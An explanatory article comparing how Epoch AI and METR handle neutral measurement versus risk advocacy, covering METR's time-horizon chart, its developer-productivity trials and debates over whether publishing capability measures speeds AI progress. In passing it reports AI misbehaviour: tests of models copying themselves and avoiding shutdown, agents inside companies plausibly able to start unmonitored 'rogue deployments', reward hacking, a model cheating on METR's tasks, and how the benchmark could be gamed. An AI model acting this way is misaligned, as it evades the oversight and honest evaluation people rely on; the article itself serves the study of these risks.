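# Neutral measurement and risk advocacy in AI evaluation organizations

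## Epoch AI, METR and the choice between measuring and advocating

An AI evaluation organization is a body outside the AI companies that tests AI systems, or tracks AI progress more broadly, and publishes what it finds. Its staff might write a benchmark, which is a set of problems used to score each new model, give a model a computer and see how much of a day's work it can do, or compile figures on chips, data centers and spending. Some evaluators also test unreleased models by agreement with the companies developing them. Governments run a few of these organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI and METR are American nonprofits whose figures are often cited in debates about the future of AI.

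Such work is in demand because the few people who build AI hold most of the information about it, as Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025). Policymakers, journalists and other industries get a limited and late view. Epoch's clients include Google, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to know how much electricity AI will need. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most general AI models.

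Evaluation results reach many readers who never deal with the evaluators. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who once built a task for METR's test suite, traces how people used METR's best-known chart after publication. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that both optimists and people who fear AI had seized on it. Rogé Karma drew on it in the Atlantic when asking whether AI spending was a bubble. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on", citing METR's data. The essayist suspects that the chart has done more to attract investment than to encourage caution, but admits to being unsure. The evidence is a handful of prominent articles, though they do show that the chart reached a wide range of readers.

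An evaluator whose readers want opposite things has to decide whether to publish only its measurements or also say what it thinks they mean. A neutral evaluator takes no official position on whether AI progress is good or what policy should be. Risk advocacy means arguing in public that AI poses serious dangers, or that somebody should take particular measures against them. Many positions fall between the two. For example, an evaluator that reports, after testing, that a model could help a novice make a weapon has judged a danger without asking legislators to act.

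### Epoch AI

In 2021 a group of volunteers began collecting data on hundreds of machine-learning models. They thought the field ran too much on "hype and vibes", according to *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's account of its mission and history. Early in 2022 they published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper on how much computation developers had used to train more than a hundred models. The Economist and the OECD featured the work. The group founded Epoch that April, with a founding team of seven and Sevilla as director.

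Epoch AI's purpose in 2022 was narrower than it is now, and closer to the concerns of people who worry about AI. In *Announcing Epoch*, from June 2022, the founders set out to "clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They said that grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers needed the answer. A footnote cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, that the speed of the transition matters a great deal to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Some months later, the group wrote in its *2022 impact report* that it wanted to "enable better governance" and to study which levers could influence AI progress.

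Epoch's first $1.96 million was a grant from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is the largest philanthropic funder of work to reduce severe risks from AI. Many donors in this field, and many of the researchers they pay, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Rethink Priorities, a research group from the same movement, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, the established charity that receives money on a young project's behalf. These ties don't show that donors steered the research, but they explain why an outsider in 2022 could have taken Epoch for the statistics office of the AI safety movement, and why its later insistence on neutrality looks partly like a departure from its origins.

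Today Epoch keeps public databases of models, chips, data centers and investment, tests new models itself, and sells research and consulting to companies and governments. Its best-known product is FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch built it because it expected such problems to show how well AI handles novel, difficult reasoning. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this too late and lost some trust.

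### METR

METR, pronounced "meter", stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2022, then left to form ARC Evals. Wikipedia's *METR* describes ARC Evals as the evaluation division of the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude, respectively. Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, described the team's main interest as autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could survive on a cloud server, acquire money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. That question came from a theory of how AI might become dangerous, not from an interest in how useful AI was to business.

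Some people mistook these early tests for official inspections. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had run informal pilots and had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its first priority was to develop the science of evaluations so that others could use it too.

METR's *Updates*, a dated log of its announcements, records how the organization became independent. On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it would leave the Alignment Research Center. A week later it published a case for responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company commits in advance to strengthen its safeguards, or to halt, if tests show that its models have reached certain dangerous abilities. On 4 December it became a separate nonprofit under the name METR, so it was already recommending a policy to AI companies before it had its present name. The log's oldest entry, from June 2023, is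 a response to a federal agency's request for comment on AI accountability.

Outside the field, METR is famous for one measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, opened episode *47* (2026) with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, though the model itself may finish much sooner or later.

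The measure became famous because the horizon was growing so quickly. METR's original paper found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years, and METR still lists this result first among its achievements in *Why donate?*. In November 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

Besides producing the chart, METR has moved further into judging danger directly. In the first half of 2026 it published a Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding, that AI agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is a research finding supported by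 evidence, but it also depended on METR's decisions to look for rogue deployments and to call them plausible.

### Two missions

Epoch says it wants to give everyone who thinks about AI the same scientific groundwork, "neutral to any specific agenda", so that good data can guide decisions. METR's mission is to find and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes".

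In both sentences, the organization produces evidence and other people decide what to do. METR also names an outcome it wants the world to avoid, while Epoch names none. Epoch can therefore count it as a success whether its data lead a government to restrict AI or an investor to build more of it. Sevilla, the director, does not expect to agree with every decision that Epoch's work informs, but thinks people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. Epoch will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI, provided that their main purpose is public understanding. Sevilla writes that the staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organization is "decidedly neutral" on the question.

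METR could hardly say the same. It thinks AI systems will probably, at some point, be able to do most of what people can do, with potential for enormous good and enormous harm. It particularly fears loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. METR argues that this could happen without anybody wanting it, since decision-makers may miss the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate, and events could then move too fast for a response. It concludes that the world needs early warnings based on evidence. To turn a measurement into a warning, somebody has to decide beforehand what would count as alarming.

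METR's earlier mission, preserved in *Measuring is not enough anymore*, was to "develop scientific methods to assess catastrophic risks" from AI systems' autonomous capabilities and to "enable good decision-making about their development". Its concern with catastrophe therefore predates the current mission statement. METR used to promise methods, and it now promises published evidence on safeguards as well as capabilities. Its purpose has also become more specific. Epoch could endorse "good decision-making" too, whereas METR's current goal of avoiding catastrophic mistakes favors a particular outcome.

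The EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* quotes another early, still milder statement from METR's old website, in which METR's purpose is to build the science of risk assessment "so that humanity is informed" before humanity develops transformative AI. METR's home page in late 2026 keeps some of that mildness, as METR undertakes simply to inform the public about "the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems". The phrase puts risks first, though it may be a mistake to read much into the word order.

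Epoch's statements have moved the opposite way over the same period. The founders' interest in governance and levers no longer appears in them. They now include a commitment to "stay impartial", and Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organization as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". Epoch began by forecasting transformative AI for safety-minded grantmakers, and now offers its work to anyone who reasons seriously about AI, whatever their politics.

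### How far the contrast goes

Barnes's own account of METR's strategy sounds much more like Epoch than METR's mission statement does. It appears in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 24 February 2026 post about a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. Barnes wrote that METR should keep trying to answer the question of how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and in doing so should "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade".

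The reasoning is that an independent expert body with few conflicts of interest can advise the world and act as a counterweight to the AI companies. If politicians later become much more willing to act, it can help make their response well informed. Barnes thought the strategy had stayed roughly the same throughout METR's existence, but acknowledged that this memory might be wrong and that earlier versions may have put more weight on companies' conditional commitments.

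In that comment, Barnes uses "neutral" to describe a manner of speaking, the way a doctor can explain a scan calmly and without pressure while very much wanting the patient to live. METR is deliberately boring, but it still has a goal. Epoch's neutrality extends to goals as well, since the organization declines to say whether it hopes AI will advance.

Barnes said in AXRP episode *34* (2024) that METR did policy work alongside its evaluations and made recommendations along the lines of responsible scaling policies, including which safeguards a given test result should call for. METR has sent suggestions to several US agencies on proposed rules and guidance, and in September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on incidents with AI agents. By the definitions above, part of this work is risk advocacy, even if METR presents it in a dry tone.

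Epoch is less detached than the word "neutral" implies. It does not recommend policies, but it will analyse the effects of a proposed rule, and Sevilla encourages staff to give their personal opinions. It also chooses its subjects by judging what will matter most for the future of AI. Two of its co-founders have since acted on very different convictions. Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and Tamay Besiroglu left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which produces data for automating human work. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher on Epoch AI's staff list earlier in 2026, is now on METR's technical staff.

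Barnes has also written about why researchers and AI company employees rarely criticize the companies over safety in public. Barnes named three main pressures: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a general desire to be "neutral experts rather than an advocacy group". Barnes reported feeling restricted too. This is one person's recollection, but Barnes founded an organization that relies on being seen as a neutral expert, and the account suggests that such a reputation can keep true and useful criticism out of the public debate. Epoch has the opposite worry, that people who suspect an agenda will stop believing the data.

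Nor do the two organizations sit at the same point on every question. METR argues for safeguards and has taken no payment from frontier AI companies for evaluations, Barnes reports, while Epoch argues for no policy and sold OpenAI a benchmark. A stance on measuring and advocating is really the sum of several smaller decisions, and an organization can be strict on one and relaxed on the next:

- An evaluator first chooses what to measure, and a test of mathematical reasoning will put different facts in front of the public than a test of whether an AI can copy itself to another computer.
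- It chooses how to word a result that readers may stretch, as METR (2025) found when it had to report that software developers worked more slowly with AI tools without implying that the tools were useless in general.
- It decides whether to say how dangerous a system is or to leave readers to work that out from the scores.
- It can recommend policy to governments and companies, confine itself to the likely effects of other people's proposals, or keep off the subject.
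- It settles what staff may say under their own names, and what they may do with their expertise when they leave.
- It decides whose money to take, when AI companies, governments, investors and safety philanthropy each have some stake in what the numbers turn out to be.

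## Choosing what to measure

Nobody can test everything an AI system does, so an evaluator's choice of tests depends on what its staff think is important. Somebody who worries about jobs might test AI systems on office work. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, would like to know how often people choose an AI therapist over a human one, and how many people download AI-written fiction. METR tests AI agents mostly on software engineering, machine-learning research and cybersecurity. Researchers could measure any of these things accurately and publish the results without comment, but each set of results would lead to a different public discussion.

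### Why METR measures autonomy

METR chooses what to measure based on the risks it fears. It began with autonomous replication, and Beth Barnes described the test in an early talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. The team wrote a small amount of code that let a language model run programs, which made it more like an agent. They then checked whether the model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, if necessary after training it further to do so.

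The time horizon covers far more than this one scenario, but the motive is similar. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind it, told AXRP that METR worries most about a rapid acceleration in AI progress. AI companies make progress with computing power, data and skilled labor, and if AI systems could supply the labor, progress might become very fast. One company could gain enormous power, and its reasons for thinking its AI safe could stop being valid before anybody noticed, for example because the system had learned how the company tests it. Rein doesn't treat this as settled, since computing power and data may hold progress back however many AI researchers a company can run. METR wants to know how close the world is to such an acceleration, which depends largely on how good AI systems are at software and machine-learning research.

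Two METR researchers gave much the same reason in a July 2026 note, after working with seven economists on simple models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. They wrote that METR's priority is to assess risk and that capability forecasts are one input. METR (2026) published the note without endorsing every view in it.

Rein's other reasons are more practical. Developers concentrate on these fields, so results there may be an early sign of what AI will later do elsewhere. A script can also check whether a program works, but it is very hard to write one that tells good fiction from bad. Rein concedes that tests in the fields developers care about most will overstate AI's ability at everything else.

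*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, ranked tasks by how long they take people who already have the relevant skills. Many benchmarks instead rank tasks by how few people can do them. Rein had worked on one of these, GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and by 2025 models had nearly mastered it. Yet models that could solve mathematics Olympiad problems still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight, so METR chose time instead. This largely sets expertise aside and, Rein hopes, gets closer to agency, the ability to carry out a long series of steps toward a goal. Agency is also what matters most to people who fear AI systems acting on their own.

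The same concern affects which models appear on the chart. METR updates the results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it explains that it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess autonomy-related risks and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. These choices need not bias any individual measurement. A researcher who wasn't worried about those risks should get the same horizon from the same tasks, but might never have thought to run them.

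### How Epoch picks its questions

Epoch AI chooses what to measure using what it calls an "opinionated view" of which questions matter most for understanding AI, rather than starting from a particular disaster. It says this view led it early to data scarcity, the possibility that developers will run short of training data, and to inference-time scaling, in which a model gives better answers by computing for longer.

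Before taking on a partner, Epoch considers whether the partner will make decisions that affect the course of AI, ideally in government, and whether Epoch can learn from them. It also considers whether the project will deepen its understanding of AI, whether it can publish the work, and whether it will have full editorial independence. Finally, it checks whether the price is at least what an industry consultant would charge, so that it doesn't subsidize a company. For a benchmark, the main criterion is whether it will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading.

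These questions don't cover whether a project would make AI safer or more dangerous. Epoch acknowledges that FrontierMath may help advance AI, as may its studies of what limits scaling and its work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it. Epoch judges these projects by their main purpose, which is public understanding.

That rule is about purpose, so a benchmark that helped developers much more than it informed the public would still pass, as long as Epoch built it for the public. This could easily happen, since OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and companies don't usually pay for tests they have no use for.

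Epoch's defense depends on Sevilla's belief that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. This empirical claim could be false. One reader of Sevilla's explanation replied that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment. The reply is more a quip than an argument, but it challenges the right premise. If better information mainly helps those who can act on it fastest, and those are the companies building AI, Epoch could satisfy all six of its questions and still make matters worse by its own staff's standards.

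METR and Epoch AI often measure similar things for different reasons. They worked together on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures alongside other benchmark results. METR measures time horizons to warn the world, while Epoch treats them as another indicator of progress.

### The objection that measuring speeds up AI

Some people who share METR's fears think its best-known measure, the time horizon, makes things worse. The fullest statement of this view is *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an anonymous essay dated 24 June 2026 that also appeared on LessWrong. It begins with the question of whose decisions the time horizon informs. Safety researchers use the measure to plan their work, but the essayist thinks the most widely read coverage of it did little to emphasize safety.

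The main example is the venture capital firm Sequoia's enthusiasm for METR's curve. Sequoia's *2026* extrapolated the seven-month doubling and concluded that agents should reliably complete a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. It also told readers that they would soon be able to hire an agent.

The essayist then argues that when AI takes over labor, companies, investors and suppliers collect the profit, while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe and lost jobs. A chart of AI progress is therefore more useful to the people who profit. The essayist thinks the general public learns little from it, because many people use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it could do about six months ago. This is the weakest step in the argument, because using a chatbot every day doesn't show people how fast AI is becoming able to do longer tasks, and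 that rate was METR's main finding.

Journalists, and METR itself, have made a more troubling comparison, likening the time horizon to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies treated that rate as normal and invested enough to keep up, for fear of falling behind. The essayist thinks the time horizon likewise causes the progress it predicts and, with some doubt, concludes that it raises the risk on balance. This can happen even if companies don't train on METR's tasks or aim for a higher score, as long as people expect the trend to continue and spend accordingly.

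The essayist would rather see measurements that are "opinionated on how AI development should continue", such as measurements of monitorability, which is how easily people or other AI systems can tell, by watching a model at work, that it is doing something it shouldn't. One reason to care about this, Barnes said in the podcast interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, is that models have so far been poor at reasoning except out loud in English, which people can read, and that may be about to change. Companies competing on a monitorability test would probably produce AI that is easier to watch, while competition on time horizons produces AI that can do more on its own.

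An evaluator choosing a new measure could usefully ask what would happen if every company tried to maximize it. But a monitorability score doesn't show when monitoring becomes urgent. Open Philanthropy pointed out in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments, such as responsible scaling policies, also depend on accurate measurements of ability. A reader commenting on *Measuring is not enough anymore* noted that METR had extrapolated the time horizon to conclude that the next six months of development would pose little risk from the dangers it assessed, so the general measure already feeds into METR's more opinionated work.

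METR was also moving in the essayist's direction before the essay appeared. By autumn 2025, it had a separate program to study how well automated monitors catch bad behavior by AI. It has since tested the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Replies from METR and Paul Christiano

A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered much the same worry on LessWrong when the best models could do tasks that take people a couple of hours. A critic there found the time horizon very helpful for forecasting but called it "approximately the last benchmark I want the labs to be optimizing", because it rewards models for acting independently for long periods on tasks relevant to self-improvement.

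The researcher replied that AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were aiming for it, but the public did not know this. The researcher said METR was telling the public what the companies thought, and helping policymakers and company safety teams act on it. If METR's work had mainly increased investment in self-improvement, the researcher expected that companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would be choosing suppliers by time horizon, and public or leaked roadmaps would include time-horizon targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. None of this seemed to be happening.

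The researcher admitted that a prominent measure will create some hype, but said METR had tried to limit it. METR didn't color the models by company or publish a leaderboard, and it kept many of its tasks private, though mainly to keep the test valid. It discussed risks in several parts of the paper, added caveats and did follow-up studies. METR could also have published less often, made a worse benchmark or sought less publicity, but the researcher found none of these options appealing.

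These precautions make it harder to use the chart as a scoreboard between companies, but they do little about the essayist's main concern, belief in the trend itself. Sequoia needed only the slope of the line. Keeping the tasks private also has limits, because METR has published a description of each task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most at the time and that many of these were cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its score by training on such contests. The post doesn't accuse any company of having done this.

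A participant in the LessWrong discussion, writing as an employee of an AI company, supported the METR researcher. This person said that most customers don't know or care about benchmarks, and that the company had reasons unrelated to METR for working on long tasks and AI research. An employee has an interest in saying so, but is also well placed to know the company's reasons.

Public statements support the claim that companies had already made up their minds. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". The same year, Google DeepMind announced an AI system that improves algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. These statements also make it harder to argue that the public had no way of knowing. In 2026 Anthropic published its own account, *When AI builds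 itself*, which uses public benchmarks and previously unreported internal data. An independent number is still valuable because companies have their own reasons for describing their progress as they do. But METR's chart reveals less than it did in early 2025, and its value to the public has probably fallen.

Paul Christiano (2023), whose Alignment Research Center then housed METR's team, had already defended this kind of work in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano accepted that publishing what AI can do would attract some investment, but argued that this does less harm than it seems to and that publishing has a large benefit.

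The harm is smaller partly because early progress slows later progress. If somebody speeds up AI by one day now by improving AI agents, they use up easy improvements that others would have found in time. Christiano guessed that this slows later progress by half a day, with anything from none to 0.9 of a day being plausible. Christiano also guessed that a day later on, when researchers have powerful systems to study, is worth about two days now, so the half day gained later would roughly make up for the day lost. For policy work, Christiano thought later days were worth even more, which would move the result toward a net gain. But if later progress barely slows, the speedup is still a net loss.

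Christiano expected governments and companies to respond to clear evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought the people racing ahead learn the least from this evidence because they already know their models well. AI is most dangerous when its abilities surprise people. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harms.

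Christiano made clear that the figures are one person's intuitions, and had encouraged the team to do this work. Part of the argument also now looks wrong. Christiano thought better agents might be good for safety because people would build them out of steps that humans could understand. Christiano also thought such agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means earning the points without doing the task properly. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted this, expecting developers to train agents by trial and error on whole tasks. The commenter's prediction was more accurate. By January 2026, METR (2026) was describing models as extensively trained on tasks that a computer can grade, and reviewers at METR now check its test runs for reward hacks.

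This doesn't refute Christiano's main argument, since the same commenter still thought sharing information was good overall. Another participant in these debates raised a harder objection, arguing that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities arrived and that people should be working on hard limits now. Early warning helps only if somebody can act on it. The strongest point the essayist could find in METR's favor was that governments seem to notice the chart, but the example was a piece by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, which is weak support for a claim about governments.

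### Evidence that would settle the question

METR published the chart in March 2025, and the reader who commented on the essay observed that it can't have influenced any model released before then. Rein told AXRP that the first version, from December 2024, used only that year's models and showed the horizon doubling every four months. The seven-month figure came from adding older models. The faster pace had therefore begun before METR published anything, and the doubling time METR reported in November 2026, about 3.6 months, isn't very different. This is evidence against the chart having a large effect on the pace of progress, though a steady trend could also hide a boost from publicity that offset a slowdown elsewhere.

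The same reader also argued that such trends are closer to laws of physics than to Moore's law, because they don't depend on anyone's will. But Rein sees the time horizon as something like an economic trend, the result of firms competing with money and computing power. That suggests the trend does depend on people's decisions, since investors' beliefs affect how much money is available.

If companies were aiming at METR's measure, software skills should have improved faster than abilities that no famous chart tracks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, which is some evidence against such targeting. But comparing fields can't rule out the essayist's scenario, in which excitement over the chart brings in money that improves everything at once.

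Testing that would require looking at investors. METR's figure often comes out after the model does, because testing takes at least a week or two, and METR logs the date it adds each model. An economist could therefore check whether AI share prices or funding rounds respond to the figure separately from the model. Interviews could also help if they asked people what they had believed before they saw the chart. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that leading researchers who expect self-improving AI within a few years often cite METR's benchmark to support their view, but they may have held that view already.

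The METR researcher's test, which looks for roadmaps and sales pitches stated in units of time horizon, is good at identifying companies that aim for the number. Finding none is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies keep most of their plans confidential and can run similar tests in private. The parallel with Moore's law is also open to doubt, because a chipmaker can design a chip to have a given number of transistors, whereas an AI company learns a model's time horizon only by testing it.

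Any future speed-up will be even harder to trace to publicity, because AI now contributes to progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work.

The kind of race the companies are in also matters. In one game-theoretic model, public knowledge of everyone's abilities is the most dangerous condition only when extra investment strongly affects who wins. When investment matters less, keeping abilities private either increases the danger or makes no difference. Someone who thinks a small lead in AI could become permanent has more reason to worry about METR's chart than someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level.

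### Signs of a badly chosen measure

Some poor choices become obvious when the test stops working. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models, and it has since built harder ones. A measure can come to depend on very few tasks long before that point. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example with 14 tasks. Models may also find ways around the test. The reader who commented on *Measuring is not enough anymore* said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't give it a time horizon.

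Another warning sign is a score that keeps rising while the ability it is supposed to represent does not. METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole of their work than when a program checked it. METR explained that this is hard to fix because companies can train on any task that a computer can grade, so a test that didn't overstate AI's ability would have to be more realistic than any training task the companies have managed to build. Such tasks would be valuable to the companies METR is testing, which is another reason to keep them private. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further and calls METR's tasks contrived.

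A measure that works as designed but helps the wrong people is harder to notice, because nothing in the data will look odd. The essayist's method of asking who cites a figure and what they do next is one of the few ways to find out, and it can reveal good effects as well as bad ones. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a British radio station's report on METR's chart, described "excitement and unease" among the people who follow it, so the people at METR who wanted to warn the public had reached at least some of it.

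## Wording a result that people will read in opposite ways

In July 2025 METR reported that experienced programmers had worked more slowly when they could use AI. The result seemed to contradict METR's well-known chart showing AI agents completing longer and longer programming tasks. It also went against the views of many METR researchers, who thought AI systems were already impressive and improving fast. They expected people to stretch the finding into a claim that AI tools were useless.

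### The developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR study of 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers who used AI mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

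The team fixed the tasks before flipping the coin because AI can inflate other measures of output. An assistant that writes wordier code adds lines without getting more done, and a developer can split one job into several. It is harder to distort the time somebody spends on a job they described beforehand. The team defined the effect of AI as:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI barred) − 1

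S is negative if AI saved time and positive if tasks took longer with AI. To estimate S, the team used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for how hard each task was.

Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a speedup, with economists expecting the work to take 39% less time and machine-learning researchers 38% less.

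To find out why, the team labeled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence that six did not, and couldn't tell for the other ten. Many of the likely causes were particular to expert developers working on big, mature projects with strict standards. The team therefore cautions that AI may well help in other settings, and that later models may help in this one.

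### Choosing the headline

METR later explained that its hardest wording decision was the title of the main chart, because it expected people to share the chart without the paper.

METR could have given the data and left the conclusion to the reader, for example by using the paper's neutral title for the chart. That would have kept METR's opinions out of the summary. But hurried readers would have drawn their own conclusions, and people who knew less about the study, and were perhaps less careful, would have written the short version that everybody repeated.

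METR also considered the wording "Developers Overestimate Speedup". This had good statistical support, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from the speedup developers had forecast and believed they got. METR thought developers' misjudgement was more likely than the slowdown to hold elsewhere, and the wording gave less encouragement to people who wanted to hear that AI was useless. But the choice depended on METR being right about what readers should conclude. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead people.

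METR eventually built the title around "AI Slows Down Developers". It was confident that it had measured a real effect on these developers and thought the effect should be stated clearly, particularly because the finding was in tension with the time horizon results. METR then added context to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

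Naming the slowdown was arguably the right choice, even though the misjudgement was the better-supported finding. The misjudgement was also more comfortable for METR's staff, who would have had trouble telling whether they were choosing it for the evidence or for the comfort, and no statistical argument could have settled that. Naming the slowdown avoided the risk of favoring their own side without noticing.

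People overgeneralized the result despite the caveats. In April 2026, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that AI skeptics had seized on the study as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. The Star also ran the article, under the title *How do you measure an AI boom?*

METR drew some firmer principles from the episode. It tries not to chase clicks at the expense of understanding, and it aims to convince informed, skeptical readers rather than build tests that would stir up emotion but that it finds meaningless. It sees a place for more "advocacy-shaped" communication, but generally puts accuracy and rigor first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence". These principles rule out exaggeration, but they don't help much in choosing between two accurate headlines, which was METR's problem here.

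### A follow-up that readers could not agree on

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR called these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that AI had probably sped developers up by more than the trial could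 show.

Readers interpreted METR's follow-up in quite different ways. Roose wrote that METR now put the real effect at a speedup of about 20%, which is close to the figure for the ten returning developers but leaves out the much smaller one for the other 47. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts announcing an 18% productivity boost because METR itself had called the data unreliable. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, described the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged" in the follow-up, although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

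That last mistake most likely came from a minus sign. METR wrote "a speedup of -18%", following the formula in its paper, where negative numbers mean time saved. Someone who remembered a 19% slowdown could easily read this as another slowdown of nearly the same size. "Tasks took 18% less time" would have been much harder to misread.

### The graph that everybody cites

METR had already seen many people read its time horizon graph as a claim about all kinds of work, but METR was only comfortable making claims about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the accompanying blog post.

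The wording differed slightly between the time horizon paper and the blog post. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), as the paper was later titled, forecast that if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. The blog post's summary left out that condition and predicted that agents would do a large fraction of days-long or weeks-long software tasks in under a decade.

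Roose called the graph a Rorschach test because people saw different things in it. Optimists saw machines that could soon do most of what skilled people do, and worried readers saw coming catastrophe. Some chief executives changed their company's strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. Roose pointed out that the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do or how likely an AI takeover is.

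Campaigners have found the graph just as useful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped start advocacy for slowing AI down, and they name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They add that it presumably also persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns.

Opposite camps can both cite METR's graph without METR having worded it badly. An investor and a campaigner can agree that AI is improving quickly at software and disagree about whether that is good news. The worrying readings are those that get the measurement wrong. Benjamin Todd's is subtler than Roose's. He observed that most valuable work is ill-defined and involves coordinating with other people, which AI did badly, and then wrote that the graph "suggests that's about to change", but the graph includes almost no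 work of that kind.

METR now corrects such misreadings one by one on its web page for the graph. A two-hour horizon, for example, describes what a new hire or freelancer without knowledge of the project could do in two hours, so it doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job. Success is uneven even on METR's tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

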